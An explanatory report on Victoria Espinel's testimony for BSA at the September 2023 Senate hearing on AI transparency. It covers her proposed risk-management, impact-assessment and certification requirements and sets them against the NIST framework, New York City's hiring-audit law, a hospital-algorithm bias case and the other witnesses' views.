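# Victoria Espinel's testimony at the 2023 Senate hearing on AI transparency

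## What was the hearing, and whom did Victoria Espinel represent?

On 12 September 2023, the United States Senate's subcommittee on consumer protection, product safety and data security held a hearing titled "The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence". The subcommittee is part of the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, chaired the hearing. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). The first witness was Victoria Espinel, who runs BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association of software companies. She told the senators that voluntary good practice was not enough and that Congress should pass an AI law without waiting.

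The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has four witnesses in this order:

- Victoria Espinel, chief executive of BSA.
- Ramayya Krishnan, a professor of management science at Carnegie Mellon University and dean of its Heinz College.
- Sam Gregory, executive director of WITNESS, a human rights organization that works with video.
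- Rob Strayer, executive vice president of policy at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade association of technology companies.

Hickenlooper (2023), in *Opening Statement As Delivered*, said the hearing was meant to help Americans understand what AI can and cannot do, reduce its risks to consumers, and raise public trust in it through transparency. His office's press release, *Hickenlooper Chairs Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is slightly more specific and describes the senators identifying beneficial and "high-risk" uses of AI and weighing policies that might make it more trustworthy. Blackburn also wanted to limit harm to consumers, but she insisted that any regulation "balance safety with the preservation of an innovative economy", and she worried about giving China an advantage. The hearing took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release.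 Blackburn called that week "AI Week on the Hill", with a Judiciary Committee hearing the same afternoon and a forum for senators about to start.

"Transparency" meant several different things that afternoon. Hickenlooper had just written to the White House with Senator John Thune about standards for identifying AI-generated content, so that people can tell a fake picture from a real one. Espinel's written testimony focused on the checks a company makes on its software when that software helps decide whether somebody gets a job or a home, and did not discuss identifying AI-generated content.

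### BSA and its members

Enterprise software is software that a company sells to other organizations for use in their work, such as programs for payroll, customer records, contracts, network security or engineering design. *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (Espinel, 2023) listed 39 BSA members, including Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce, Workday, Oracle, Adobe, SAP, Cisco and Zoom. Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI were not on the list. Of the companies then best known for chatbots, only Microsoft was a member. BSA also runs programs that promote the legal use of software, an older line of work that BSA (2023) mentioned at the end of a June statement on Senate AI policy.

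An annex to the testimony describes some of what these companies sell. Walgreens uses a Databricks system to forecast demand for medicines across nearly 9,000 pharmacies. Eli Lilly built an app for its patients on Salesforce technology. DocuSign sells software that analyzes contracts. Patients deal with Walgreens or Eli Lilly and may never have heard of Databricks or Salesforce. No example in the annex has AI deciding who gets a job, a loan or a home, the decisions Espinel wanted the law to cover. Her proposal would have left the uses in the annex largely free of new rules.

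Espinel's economic argument for a law was that businesses want AI in order to grow but will buy only AI they trust, and that good rules create trust. Software sellers would benefit fairly directly. A bank considering a system that scores loan applicants, for example, cannot easily check beforehand whether it treats some applicants unfairly, but will have to answer to its regulator and customers if it does. If the law required every seller to look for such problems, the bank would have one more reason to buy. Espinel was open about this motive, and having it doesn't make her argument wrong. But the figures she offered do little to support it. She cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, which isn't evidence about whether a law would make buyers more trusting.

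The other interest is in how obligations are divided among companies. Espinel wanted Congress to distinguish between developers, the companies that design, code or produce an AI system, and deployers, the companies that use it, because they know different things. The developer can describe the data used to train the system, but generally can't see how the customer uses it after the sale. The deployer knows what the system does day to day, which employees supervise it and whether people complain.

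That is a sensible reason, and it also protects the seller from responsibility for what customers do. *Confronting Bias*, BSA's 2021 framework, divides responsibility in more detail, depending on the product. If a developer supplies the same fixed model to all its customers, the developer does most of the work of managing risk. If customers can adapt or retrain the model with their own data, the two sides share the work. If the developer builds a model to order from the customer's data, most of the obligations fall on the customer. Customers therefore take on more responsibility as they tailor the product, and tailoring is a large part of what business customers pay for. But BSA's members are customers too. "Our companies do both," Espinel told the subcommittee, and a law that placed all the responsibility on deployers would have applied to them whenever they used AI themselves.

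### Espinel's career and her 2017 testimony

Espinel came to the software industry from trade and intellectual property law. She taught both subjects at George Mason University and was the first chief US trade negotiator for intellectual property and innovation. The White House's *Victoria Espinel* dates that post to 2007, while the World Economic Forum's *Victoria A. Espinel* dates it to 2005–07. In December 2009 the Senate unanimously confirmed her as the first US Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator, responsible for drawing up the Obama administration's strategy for enforcing copyrights, patents and trademarks. She then moved to BSA, now called the Business Software Alliance, and is still its chief executive, according to its profile *Victoria A. Espinel*.

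She also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president and the federal office that coordinates AI policy. The U.S. Department of Commerce chose the committee's first 27 members before its opening meeting in May 2022. Besides Espinel, they included Krishnan and employees of the BSA members Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Workday. Espinel said in a footnote to her 2023 testimony that she was speaking as head of BSA and not for the committee.

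It was not her first appearance before the Commerce Committee on this subject. On 12 December 2017 she testified to a different subcommittee, the one for communications, technology, innovation and the internet. Espinel (2017), in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, asked for three things:

- a law, the OPEN Government Data Act, that would make non-sensitive government data easier for the public (and so for AI developers) to use;
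- trade policy that lets data move freely across borders;
- public money and incentives for AI research, education and job training.

She wanted "a flexible policy framework" around these. None of it placed a duty on companies that make or use AI. She accepted that people might reasonably ask whether AI systems treated them fairly, and she said companies would have to provide "meaningful information" about how their systems work. But she said the tools for doing so were still being developed and companies needed room to adapt.

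In the transcript of that hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), Senator Brian Schatz pressed Espinel somewhat on this position. He described a police department that buys a crime-prediction system from a vendor who refuses to show how it works, and asked how worried he should be. Espinel answered with measures that all depended on public funding or the companies' own good will: better tools and training for data scientists, more diversity in the technology workforce, more research, and companies acting immediately when they discover bias.

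This was typical at the time. Another witness, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that regulators would often not need to step in because a lender with a biased algorithm would lose good customers to its competitors. Schatz said he didn't think anybody in the Senate was talking about European-style regulation. Espinel praised a bill introduced by Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Edward Markey that would have set up an advisory committee.

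### The 2021 framework on bias

The change came in June 2021, two years before the transparency hearing and well before ChatGPT. BSA published *Confronting Bias* after a year of work with its members. On the same day, BSA (2021) called on governments to require companies to carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. An impact assessment is a documented review in which a company identifies a system's risks, estimates how much harm the system could do, and records the steps taken to reduce that harm.

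BSA used "bias" to mean that a system systematically and unjustifiably gives worse results to members of particular demographic groups. One of its examples, which Espinel used again in 2023, is a system that hospitals used to find the patients in most urgent need of care. The designers had no direct measure of need, so they had the system predict healthcare costs instead. Minority patients had historically cost less because they had less access to care, so the system ranked them below healthier white patients. This could happen even if race was not an input to the model, because the mistake was in the choice of what to predict. BSA therefore wanted companies to start their checks at the design stage and continue them after the system is in use.

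The framework lists more than 50 things a company should do during design, development and deployment. These include writing down what the system is for, who might misuse it and which groups it affects, as well as choosing a measure of fairness and recording the reason for that choice. The reason matters because, as BSA noted, there are at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and no system can satisfy them all at once. An assessment can therefore show that a company thought about fairness and made a defensible choice, but not that its system is fair in general. For high-risk systems, BSA also wanted senior management to be accountable for deciding whether to proceed.

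BSA suggested that deployers could also consult the document when choosing products and writing contracts with vendors. The bank in the earlier example could use it to get some assurance before it signs.

### The NIST framework and the senators' letter

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published guidance with a broader scope than bias, the AI Risk Management Framework. Congress had ordered it in the National AI Initiative Act, as the House Science Committee recalled in *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). It is voluntary, and it groups the work into four functions. For the bank with its loan-scoring system they would look roughly like this:

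- **Govern.** The bank sets its policies and decides who is responsible for the system, including who may switch it off.
- **Map.** It works out what the system is for, which people it affects and where it could go wrong.
- **Measure.** It tests for those problems, for instance by comparing error rates between groups of applicants.
- **Manage.** It ranks the risks it has found, deals with the worst ones first and prepares for incidents.

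The NIST framework contains no pass mark. Espinel pointed out that it openly allows for trade-offs between good qualities: a technique that protects applicants' privacy may make the system less accurate, which can in turn affect fairness. The company decides how to settle such conflicts. BSA had taken part in the consultation that led to the framework. It filed *Confronting Bias* with NIST as a comment and presented it at a NIST workshop in October 2021. Espinel was therefore recommending to Congress a framework that her association had tried to influence, though it is hard to tell how far it succeeded.

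Hickenlooper and Blackburn wanted to know whether anybody was using NIST's framework. On 19 April 2023 they sent a letter with five questions, which Senator John Hickenlooper's office (2023) published. They asked how companies planned to build and deploy safe and transparent AI for consumers, how the framework fit with what they already did, what more NIST could do to help, what they would contribute to its case studies and tutorials, and how consumers could best get the information they need to understand and trust AI products. The letter went to six trade associations and asked about their members, though Hickenlooper described it at the hearing as a letter "to tech companies". Espinel was the first addressee, and the head of ITI, Strayer's organization, was another.

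TechNet (2023), one of the six, replied on 25 May. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, briefed the senators' staff and followed up in July with its *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science & Transportation Leaders on Responsible AI* (2023). Hickenlooper told the hearing that the responses showed the framework helping companies build "accountability, transparency, and fairness into their products". The responses are weak evidence for that, because lobbying organizations were describing their own members' conduct, and the questions mostly invited them to talk about plans and good intentions. Also in July, BSA (2023) brought people from Workday, Adobe, Box and Microsoft to speak to more than 60 Senate staffers about how companies manage AI risk and why the NIST framework belonged in legislation.

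### "Not enough"

By September 2023, BSA had its own guidance, NIST had published a broader one, and the associations were telling senators that companies found it useful. Espinel said that although documents like BSA's had moved the debate forward, they "are not enough, and legislation is needed". She asked Congress to require companies to run risk management programs, conduct yearly impact assessments for high-risk uses, and publicly certify that they had done both.

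This change was less sudden than it sounded, since BSA had wanted a law on impact assessments since 2021, as it said in its June 2023 statement. The requests for a standing program and for certification went further than the 2021 announcement. Espinel's position had changed more since her 2017 testimony, when she asked Congress to supply data, open trade and research money, and left public trust to the companies. In 2023 she asked Congress to put obligations on companies, including BSA's members. She told the committee both times that public trust in AI was important, but only in 2023 did she say that economic growth depended on it. She had also described AI in 2017 as mostly advising human decision-makers, while in 2023 she discussed systems that determine whether a person is eligible for a job or for credit.

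Espinel described NIST's AI framework as one way for a company to set up the program that Congress would require. NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework was a precedent. It is voluntary for private companies but has been mandatory for federal agencies since 2017. MeriTalk reported that three House Democrats had asked the White House in July to make agencies adopt the AI framework too.

Espinel said she had changed her position partly because AI had advanced quickly since 2017 and partly because other governments were moving ahead with their own rules. She expected the European Union to finish its AI Act by the end of the year, and she warned that the United States was running out of time to shape the world's rules. BSA had made a similar remark about Europe in 2021. Companies that sell software worldwide were going to have to follow some government's AI rules anyway, and that may have made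 an American law more attractive to them than it had been in 2017, though Espinel did not put it that way.

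## What did Espinel ask Congress to require?

Espinel urged Congress to pass a law and said, "Do not wait." She argued that businesses will buy only AI they trust, that the countries with the widest adoption will gain the most jobs and growth, and that the United States would have more say over other governments' rules if it had a law of its own.

Her written statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, supports her economic argument with investment figures. Electricity and personal computers had set off investment booms of as much as 2% of US GDP, and Goldman Sachs expected US investment in AI to approach $100 billion by 2025. Like her McKinsey estimate, these figures reflect the gains from AI, not the effect of a law, and a badly written law could slow adoption.

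Espinel cited international efforts mostly to argue that Congress should act quickly. Besides the EU's AI Act, she pointed to a Japanese-led effort on common standards among the G7 countries and a British summit planned for November. Blackburn asked how BSA's members would cope with different rules around the world. Espinel replied that they could avoid the problem if the United States helped move many countries toward a common approach. That depends on the American law resembling the others, because otherwise companies would have one more set of rules to follow.

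### The three requirements

Espinel first asked Congress to require each company to have a risk management program, made up of a governance framework (policies, and people responsible for carrying them out) and a repeatable process for assessing its systems. She preferred this to a fixed list of technical requirements because AI changes quickly and the list would go out of date. A bank's program could follow the NIST framework, for example, and its compliance staff would meet the people building a loan-scoring system at set points during the work, instead of seeing the system only at the end. The disadvantage is that a regulator can confirm that the bank has such a process and still know very little about whether its loan decisions are fair.

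The second requirement was a yearly impact assessment for each high-risk use. In a written answer after the hearing, which the Senate Commerce Committee printed with the transcript, Espinel listed what a developer's assessment would generally contain:

- the intended use of the system;
- its known limitations;
- the specific high risks that are likely to occur, and what the developer did about them;
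- an overview of the type of data used for training;
- a summary of how the developer evaluated the system before selling it.

Espinel gave no such list for deployers, but she said that reducing a risk could mean changing the algorithm, protecting the data better or even reconsidering whether to use the system. She did not set a level of harm at which a company would have to stop.

Espinel relied mainly on privacy law as evidence that requiring assessments was practical. Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia already required them when companies processed sensitive personal data, sold personal data or used it for targeted advertising, and she expected seven more states to follow. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires them for activities likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. She said a company working in several states could often use one process for all of them.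 These precedents show that companies can carry out assessments, but Espinel offered no evidence of how much harm the assessments had prevented.

Finally, companies would have to certify publicly that they had met the other two requirements. Espinel wrote that her statement would focus on those two, and she never explained what a certificate would contain, who would sign it or who would check it. A company could truthfully certify that it had assessed its hiring software without disclosing what it found.

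### Which uses, and which companies?

Espinel's written list of high-risk uses covered systems that determine a person's eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to physical places of public accommodation. In reply to Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, she added government decisions about public benefits. She contrasted these with software that reminds people about a missing email attachment or changes the background on a video call. She said that requiring an assessment for such software would be a burden and would "not add a lot of value".

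Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked whether developers and deployers should both have to reduce risks before a system goes on the market. Espinel agreed that both should have obligations, but said these should reflect what each company knows. A bank, for example, knows which loans it made, so it can check whether its decisions disproportionately harmed part of the community. But it can only do this after it has started making loans, so the deployer's part of the work comes after release, while Klobuchar had asked about reducing risks beforehand.

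The bank also needs information from the developer to do its part well. Espinel wrote to Senator Peter Welch that one version of the EU's AI Act was instructive because it would require developers to tell deployers about a high-risk system's capabilities, limitations and foreseeable risks. She did not include this among her own three requirements.

Young asked how Congress should think about transparency toward consumers versus toward government. Espinel answered that consequential decisions by companies or governments should require an impact assessment. She didn't say whether consumers or regulators would get to read it.

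### What an assessment could have caught

Espinel described four stages at which bias can enter an AI system: when a company decides what the system should predict (problem formulation), when it chooses the training data, when people label that data, and when somebody puts the system to use (deployment). Her example for problem formulation was the hospital algorithm that treated past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Researchers had unusually good access to that algorithm, so we can work out fairly precisely what an assessment could have found at each stage.

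In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* how a large academic hospital used the algorithm to choose patients for a program that gives people with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

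The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

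The algorithm predicted costs well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a score that predicted cost accurately underestimated Black patients' needs relative to white patients'.

A developer could have discovered this before selling anything. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the right question to ask at the design stage, which is whether the model predicts an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues showed how to answer it by training several models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

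But an assessment that tested for the wrong thing would have passed the algorithm. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed conventional validity checks as a reliable measure. The Society of Actuaries, an outside evaluator, had already judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs, the same mistaken target the developer used.

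The next two stages would have helped less. Espinel warned about training data that underrepresents some groups, but even a perfectly representative sample would have included the lower spending on Black patients. The developer had already left out race, and that didn't help either. Espinel also worried about people making subjective judgments when they label data, but the labels here were dollar amounts from insurance claims.

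The hospital could also have found the problem once it deployed the system, because it had the medical records to check whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally sick. This wouldn't have taken an enormous dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a test of a method for finding this kind of bias on 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available. A yearly assessment could plausibly have caught the problem in the first year. Relying on the doctors was not enough, since the patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

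When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it reproduced their result on nearly 3.7 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. This is good evidence for Espinel's view that both developers and deployers should have duties, since either could have used the data it had to find the problem.

It's less clear that her law would have covered the algorithm, which would have had to "determine" eligibility for healthcare. It came close to doing that for patients above the 97th percentile. For other patients, the manufacturer could have argued that the algorithm only advised doctors, and Espinel didn't say how much influence a system needs to count as determining eligibility.

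### Chatbots, images and federal agencies

Several senators were more interested in chatbots and fake images than in loan decisions. Espinel said companies should tell people when they are talking to an AI chatbot, for instance in its first reply. For images, she favored open standards that let people check where a picture came from and whether anyone has altered it. Adobe, a BSA member, was working on such standards. She was less keen on telling people which model had produced content, because she thought they would often care more about other information. She treated all this as good practice and did not add it to her list of legal requirements.

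Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, wanted to make federal agencies follow the NIST framework when they use AI. Espinel supported that, and also supported using the framework when the government buys AI.

### What she left open

Espinel named no regulator for the new law. When Hickenlooper asked her in writing which agencies were equipped to carry out AI policy, she gave six examples, including the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. She wrote that each would contribute expertise in its own field and that they should coordinate. Her answer leaves it unclear who would check, for example, a retailer's hiring software. She also proposed no penalties in her statements or written answers.

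She was more definite about outside audits. She wrote that companies' own teams conduct impact assessments, which lets them consider information that would be hard to share with third parties without raising concerns about trade secrets and privacy. This is a reasonable point about access, but internal assessment also means that the people judging a product work for the company that wants to sell or use it. Hickenlooper asked what happens when engineers and an internal review board disagree. Espinel said the board can typically identify changes for the engineers to make, but she didn't explain how a company settles a dispute.

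She did not ask Congress to make companies publish their assessments, and she did not say whether companies would have to give them to a regulator. She called for a "strong national law" without saying whether it should displace state laws (pre-emption).

Espinel's proposal is hard to apply to general-purpose models because its duties depend on how a model is used, and the developer may not know that a bank, for example, is using its model to judge loan applications. Some of the dangers also have nothing to do with eligibility for things like loans. She wrote that nobody should use AI to facilitate cyberattacks, but she proposed no specific duty for developers to test whether their models could help with one.

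### New York City's experience with hiring tools

New York City already had a law that resembled part of her proposal. Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it ten weeks before the hearing. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received notice.

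The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, the law doesn't require the employer to act on a low ratio.

Both the New York law and Espinel's proposal call for a review every year, but they differ in most other ways:

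| | Local Law 144 | Espinel's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Hiring and promotion | Housing, work, credit, education, healthcare, insurance, public accommodation |
| Who has the duty | Employers and employment agencies | Developers and deployers |
| Who does the review | An independent auditor | The company's own staff |
| Subject of the review | Selection rates by race and gender | Intended use, risks, data, testing and mitigation |
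| What the public sees | Audit results | A certificate of compliance |
| Penalties | Civil penalties | None named |

The broader review Espinel proposed can catch bias that an impact ratio would miss, as the hospital algorithm shows. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so they crossed it about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An impact ratio would have shown no disadvantage for them. The bias appears only when a reviewer also looks at how sick the patients were.

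Early evidence on compliance with the New York law was discouraging. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used a covered tool, so the low counts don't prove that they broke the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that under the city's rules a tool counts only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, is the most important factor, or overrides other conclusions. An employer who reads the output alongside other information can decide that the law doesn't apply, and an outsider can't easily check that decision.

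DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that the New York State comptroller examined the work of New York City's DCWP from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The comptroller observed, in a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, that applicants often don't know a tool has screened them, which may help explain why DCWP received just two complaints in two years.

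DCWP promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale told clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement. More enforcement may well lead more employers to comply, but it is not yet evidence that they have.

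Espinel's proposal would probably run into the same difficulty. A company that published no certificate might be breaking the law, or it might have concluded that its software didn't "determine" anybody's eligibility. Including developers would help somewhat, because a regulator could start with the companies that sell hiring software instead of checking every employer. Congress could also require companies to record why they think the law doesn't cover a system, though Espinel did not suggest that.

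## Where did the other witnesses and the senators agree or disagree with her?

Espinel, Krishnan and Gregory all wanted a law requiring transparency, but they disagreed about who should check a company's work and which harms the law should cover. Strayer wrote that Congress should pass new AI law only where existing law was missing or insufficient. His position doesn't fit the account in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Should Mandate AI Guidelines for Transparency and Labeling, Say Witnesses* (2023), which reported on the day of the hearing that the experts had asked for a transparency law.

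All four witnesses agreed that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. Espinel, Krishnan and Strayer all recommended the NIST framework, and Krishnan and Senator Moran wanted to require federal agencies to use it. Strayer agreed with Espinel that duties should grow with risk, and gave predictive text in an email as an example of a use that needs little regulation. He also agreed that developers and deployers should have different duties.

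### Krishnan and outside checks

Krishnan complained that the leading AI vendors would not disclose what data they used to train their models. In the Senate Commerce Committee's published hearing record, he asks Congress to require two documents.

One would describe the training data. The developer of a loan-scoring system, for example, would have to state where it got its loan records, what rights it had to use them and how it had checked them for bias. Krishnan compared this to a nutrition label, and he wanted auditors to be able to verify it, as they do a company's accounts.

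The other would be a validation report for any system with a high-stakes use. NIST would write standards for fields such as health care, recruiting and criminal justice. An auditor would test the system against those standards and give assurance before anyone deployed it.

Krishnan proposed much more outside checking than Espinel did. Under her plan, a company would assess its own system and then certify that it had done so. Krishnan wanted someone outside the company to examine it, and customers to learn the result before using the system. He didn't say who would choose or pay the auditor, and an auditor who depends on the developer for business may be reluctant to fail its product.

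An outside audit also needs the right test, which the Society of Actuaries didn't have when it evaluated the hospital algorithm. A NIST standard would have helped only if it had required the auditor to compare the algorithm's scores with how sick the patients were.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, rejected the comparison with accounting in a letter to the subcommittee. He wrote that the numbers in a ledger either add up or they don't, but no metric gives the scientifically correct amount of privacy or safety. He is right that an auditor can't settle how fair a system should be, but an auditor can check whether the developer had permission to use its data or whether its reported error rates are accurate. Krishnan wanted this kind of information in the documents.

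Krishnan also had a broader view of which uses are high-stakes. He included criminal justice and self-driving cars, neither of which is on Espinel's list. His plan would require a validation report for a program that advises judges on bail, while hers might require nothing.

He also wanted a national AI response team, modeled on the computer emergency response team that the government set up after the Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988. The team would catalog failures, test models and tell everyone about fixes. Espinel's three requirements include nothing like this, so if one hospital's assessment found a biased algorithm, other hospitals with the same software might never hear about it.

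### Gregory and the limits of risk-based rules

Risk-based legislation requires someone to decide in advance which uses are risky. Gregory argued that this shifts a lot of responsibility to private companies and may leave gaps that hurt people already most at risk. He wanted Congress to start from people's rights as well as from risk.

Cantwell told the hearing about a family in Pierce County, Washington, who got a phone call in what sounded like their daughter's voice. The voice said she had been in a car accident and that a man was threatening to hurt her unless they wired $10,000. A scammer had faked the voice with AI. Espinel's law would not have required the developer of the voice-cloning software to assess it, because the software doesn't determine anybody's eligibility for a loan or a job. A rights-based law would instead focus on the daughter, who never agreed to let anyone copy her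 voice, and on what each company involved should have done to protect her.

Gregory called this a "pipeline of responsibility" that would run from the companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models that others turn into products) to app makers and the platforms that spread the results. He wanted documentation, testing before release, outside audits, and human rights impact assessments before and after release. Like Espinel, he supported impact assessments, but he wanted them for more systems and with more outside scrutiny.

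In his written answer to Welch, Gregory also said that a company should have to get users' consent before training AI on their data, because a right ought to protect people by default. A company following a purely risk-based rule could decide that the risk was low and go ahead without asking.

Gregory was less clear about how Congress would turn this into law. He mentioned constitutional values, existing data protection law and the White House's AI Bill of Rights, but he didn't list the rights a new statute should contain or say what would happen to a company that violated them. He was fairly close to Espinel on loans and jobs, since she chose her high-risk uses partly because they can affect civil rights, but much further from her on fake voices and images.

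Gregory wanted common standards for provenance, meaning a record of how somebody made and edited a picture or recording. Visible labels are easy to crop out, so he preferred to combine them with invisible watermarks and cryptographically signed data that travels with the file. He wanted the record to show how AI was used but not, by default, to identify the person who used it. He warned that governments could otherwise use these records for surveillance.

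He accepted that the law might require labels on AI-generated content in certain cases, but thought provenance tools for ordinary footage should always be voluntary. He worried that a citizen journalist might avoid them for safety reasons, and that people might then trust her real footage less than a state broadcaster's propaganda that carried provenance data.

Krishnan went further and wanted Congress to require every model that generates content, open source or not, to label its output and come with a tool for detecting the label. Cruz asked him in writing how often the best existing tools mistake authentic images for AI-generated ones. Krishnan replied with links to four papers but gave no error rate. He had told Schatz that detection without labels can mistake authentic content for AI-generated content and vice versa, and that some open-source models would always produce unlabeled content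 even if the law required labels.

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked about people who don't speak English. Gregory said that deepfakes in Spanish already existed and that many detection tools worked less well in languages other than English. An assessment based on average performance could easily miss that difference.

### Strayer and existing law

Strayer wanted the government to review existing laws before Congress wrote new ones. His examples included Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which already bans employment discrimination, including when an employer's software discriminates against women; the Federal Trade Commission Act, which covers deceptive business practices; and product liability law.

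Cruz made much the same point to Espinel in writing. She agreed that existing laws apply to AI and said BSA had encouraged agencies to look for gaps. But she argued that an impact assessment would help a company discover that its system might violate one of those laws. Discrimination is already illegal, but somebody has to notice it, and job applicants can't easily do that if they don't know that software has screened them. This is probably Espinel's best answer to Strayer.

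Espinel and Strayer also disagreed about timing. Espinel urged policymakers not to wait. Strayer said they should look at the state of international technical standards before setting requirements, because regulators can't apply a rule about risk effectively without an agreed way of measuring it. A joint committee of two international standards bodies was still working on a standard for managing AI.

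ITI had objected to mandatory assessments before. In June 2022 it testified to a House committee about the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that would have required companies to evaluate the design of their algorithms and carry out impact assessments. Strayer recalled in his statement that ITI had found these requirements premature, too prescriptive, and so broad that they might have covered all algorithms. Espinel's limit to high-risk uses would address much of the concern about breadth, but not the complaint that the requirements were premature.

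Strayer also told Welch that ITI's members were committed to conducting impact and risk assessments to reduce bias. Both associations therefore thought companies should do assessments, but they disagreed about whether Congress should require them.

This shouldn't be treated as a split between two separate groups of companies. Adobe was on BSA's member list in 2023, and Adobe's *ガバメントリレーション*, a more recent page on its government relations, lists both BSA and ITI. That doesn't prove Adobe belonged to ITI in 2023. Even if it did, a company can join an association for its work on trade or taxes, so membership alone doesn't show whether Adobe wanted mandatory assessments.

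Cruz asked Espinel to list the companies she represented that supported government-required assessments, and to say whether they supported doing them every year. She answered that BSA supported annual assessments and told him where to find its membership list. That is BSA's official position, but it's weak evidence of what each of its 39 members would have said if asked separately.

### Young's test and the missing privacy law

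Among the senators who spoke, Young was closest to Strayer. He wanted to start every discussion of an AI use by asking whether existing law already deals with the problem. Experts had persuaded him that it usually does, and he wanted Congress to target the exceptions. He didn't rule out new duties for high-risk uses. He also thought agencies would need many more people who understand AI, partly to work out how old statutes apply to it. Krishnan agreed and suggested scholarships for students who then work for the government.

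Klobuchar was closer to Espinel, and was working with Thune on a bill to make companies identify and reduce AI risks.

Several senators were more concerned with passing a privacy law. Blackburn said she had worked on one for a decade and that it should be "a first step". Moran found it "annoying" to be discussing AI when Congress had not finished privacy legislation. Hickenlooper also called for a comprehensive privacy law. Espinel had used state privacy laws as precedents for impact assessments, but she didn't ask for a federal privacy law at the hearing.

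Cantwell was worried about an online version of redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighborhoods. She said a discriminatory rule could sit inside a machine learning system for years without anybody realizing it was there. She wanted a privacy law with a firm ban on discrimination that the government could enforce after somebody had suffered substantial harm. Espinel had much the same worry but asked for a procedure that might find the problem earlier, and Congress could reasonably do both.

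Strayer supported a national privacy law too. Blackburn asked him how it should fit with AI rules, but his spoken answer is garbled in the official record and in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Hearing on the Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. In his written statement, he called privacy law a "necessary complement" to any AI law and asked the senators not to mix the two in one bill.

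### Cruz's comparison with environmental reviews

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the full committee, did not attend but filed a statement. He wanted Congress to "pause before we regulate", nearly the opposite of Espinel's advice. He argued that the United States had produced the world's most successful internet companies because it left the early internet mostly alone, and that heavy regulation of AI would help China. He listed licensing, a new agency, and "mandatory, NEPA-style impact assessments before AI can be used" among the proposals he considered extremely onerous.

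The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, such as a new highway, before deciding whether to go ahead. Cruz wrote to Espinel that these studies had started out concise but now averaged more than 600 pages, with appendices averaging over 1,000 more. They took 4.5 years on average and in some cases more than 17.

Cruz's objection about delay mostly doesn't apply to Espinel's proposal. She asked companies to do their own assessments every year and never mentioned government approval before release. A developer's assessment would cover its testing before sale, so some of the work would come before release, but the company would control the schedule and no official could hold up the product. The objection applies better to Krishnan, who wanted assurance from an auditor before deployment.

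Cost is a more serious problem. Cruz asked for "concrete evidence" of how mandatory assessments would affect large, medium and small businesses. Espinel pointed to her short list of topics and the chance of reusing one process in several states. Both points are plausible, but she gave no figures for businesses of any size. Cruz said NEPA studies were once short too, so Espinel's short list doesn't guarantee that the assessments would stay short.

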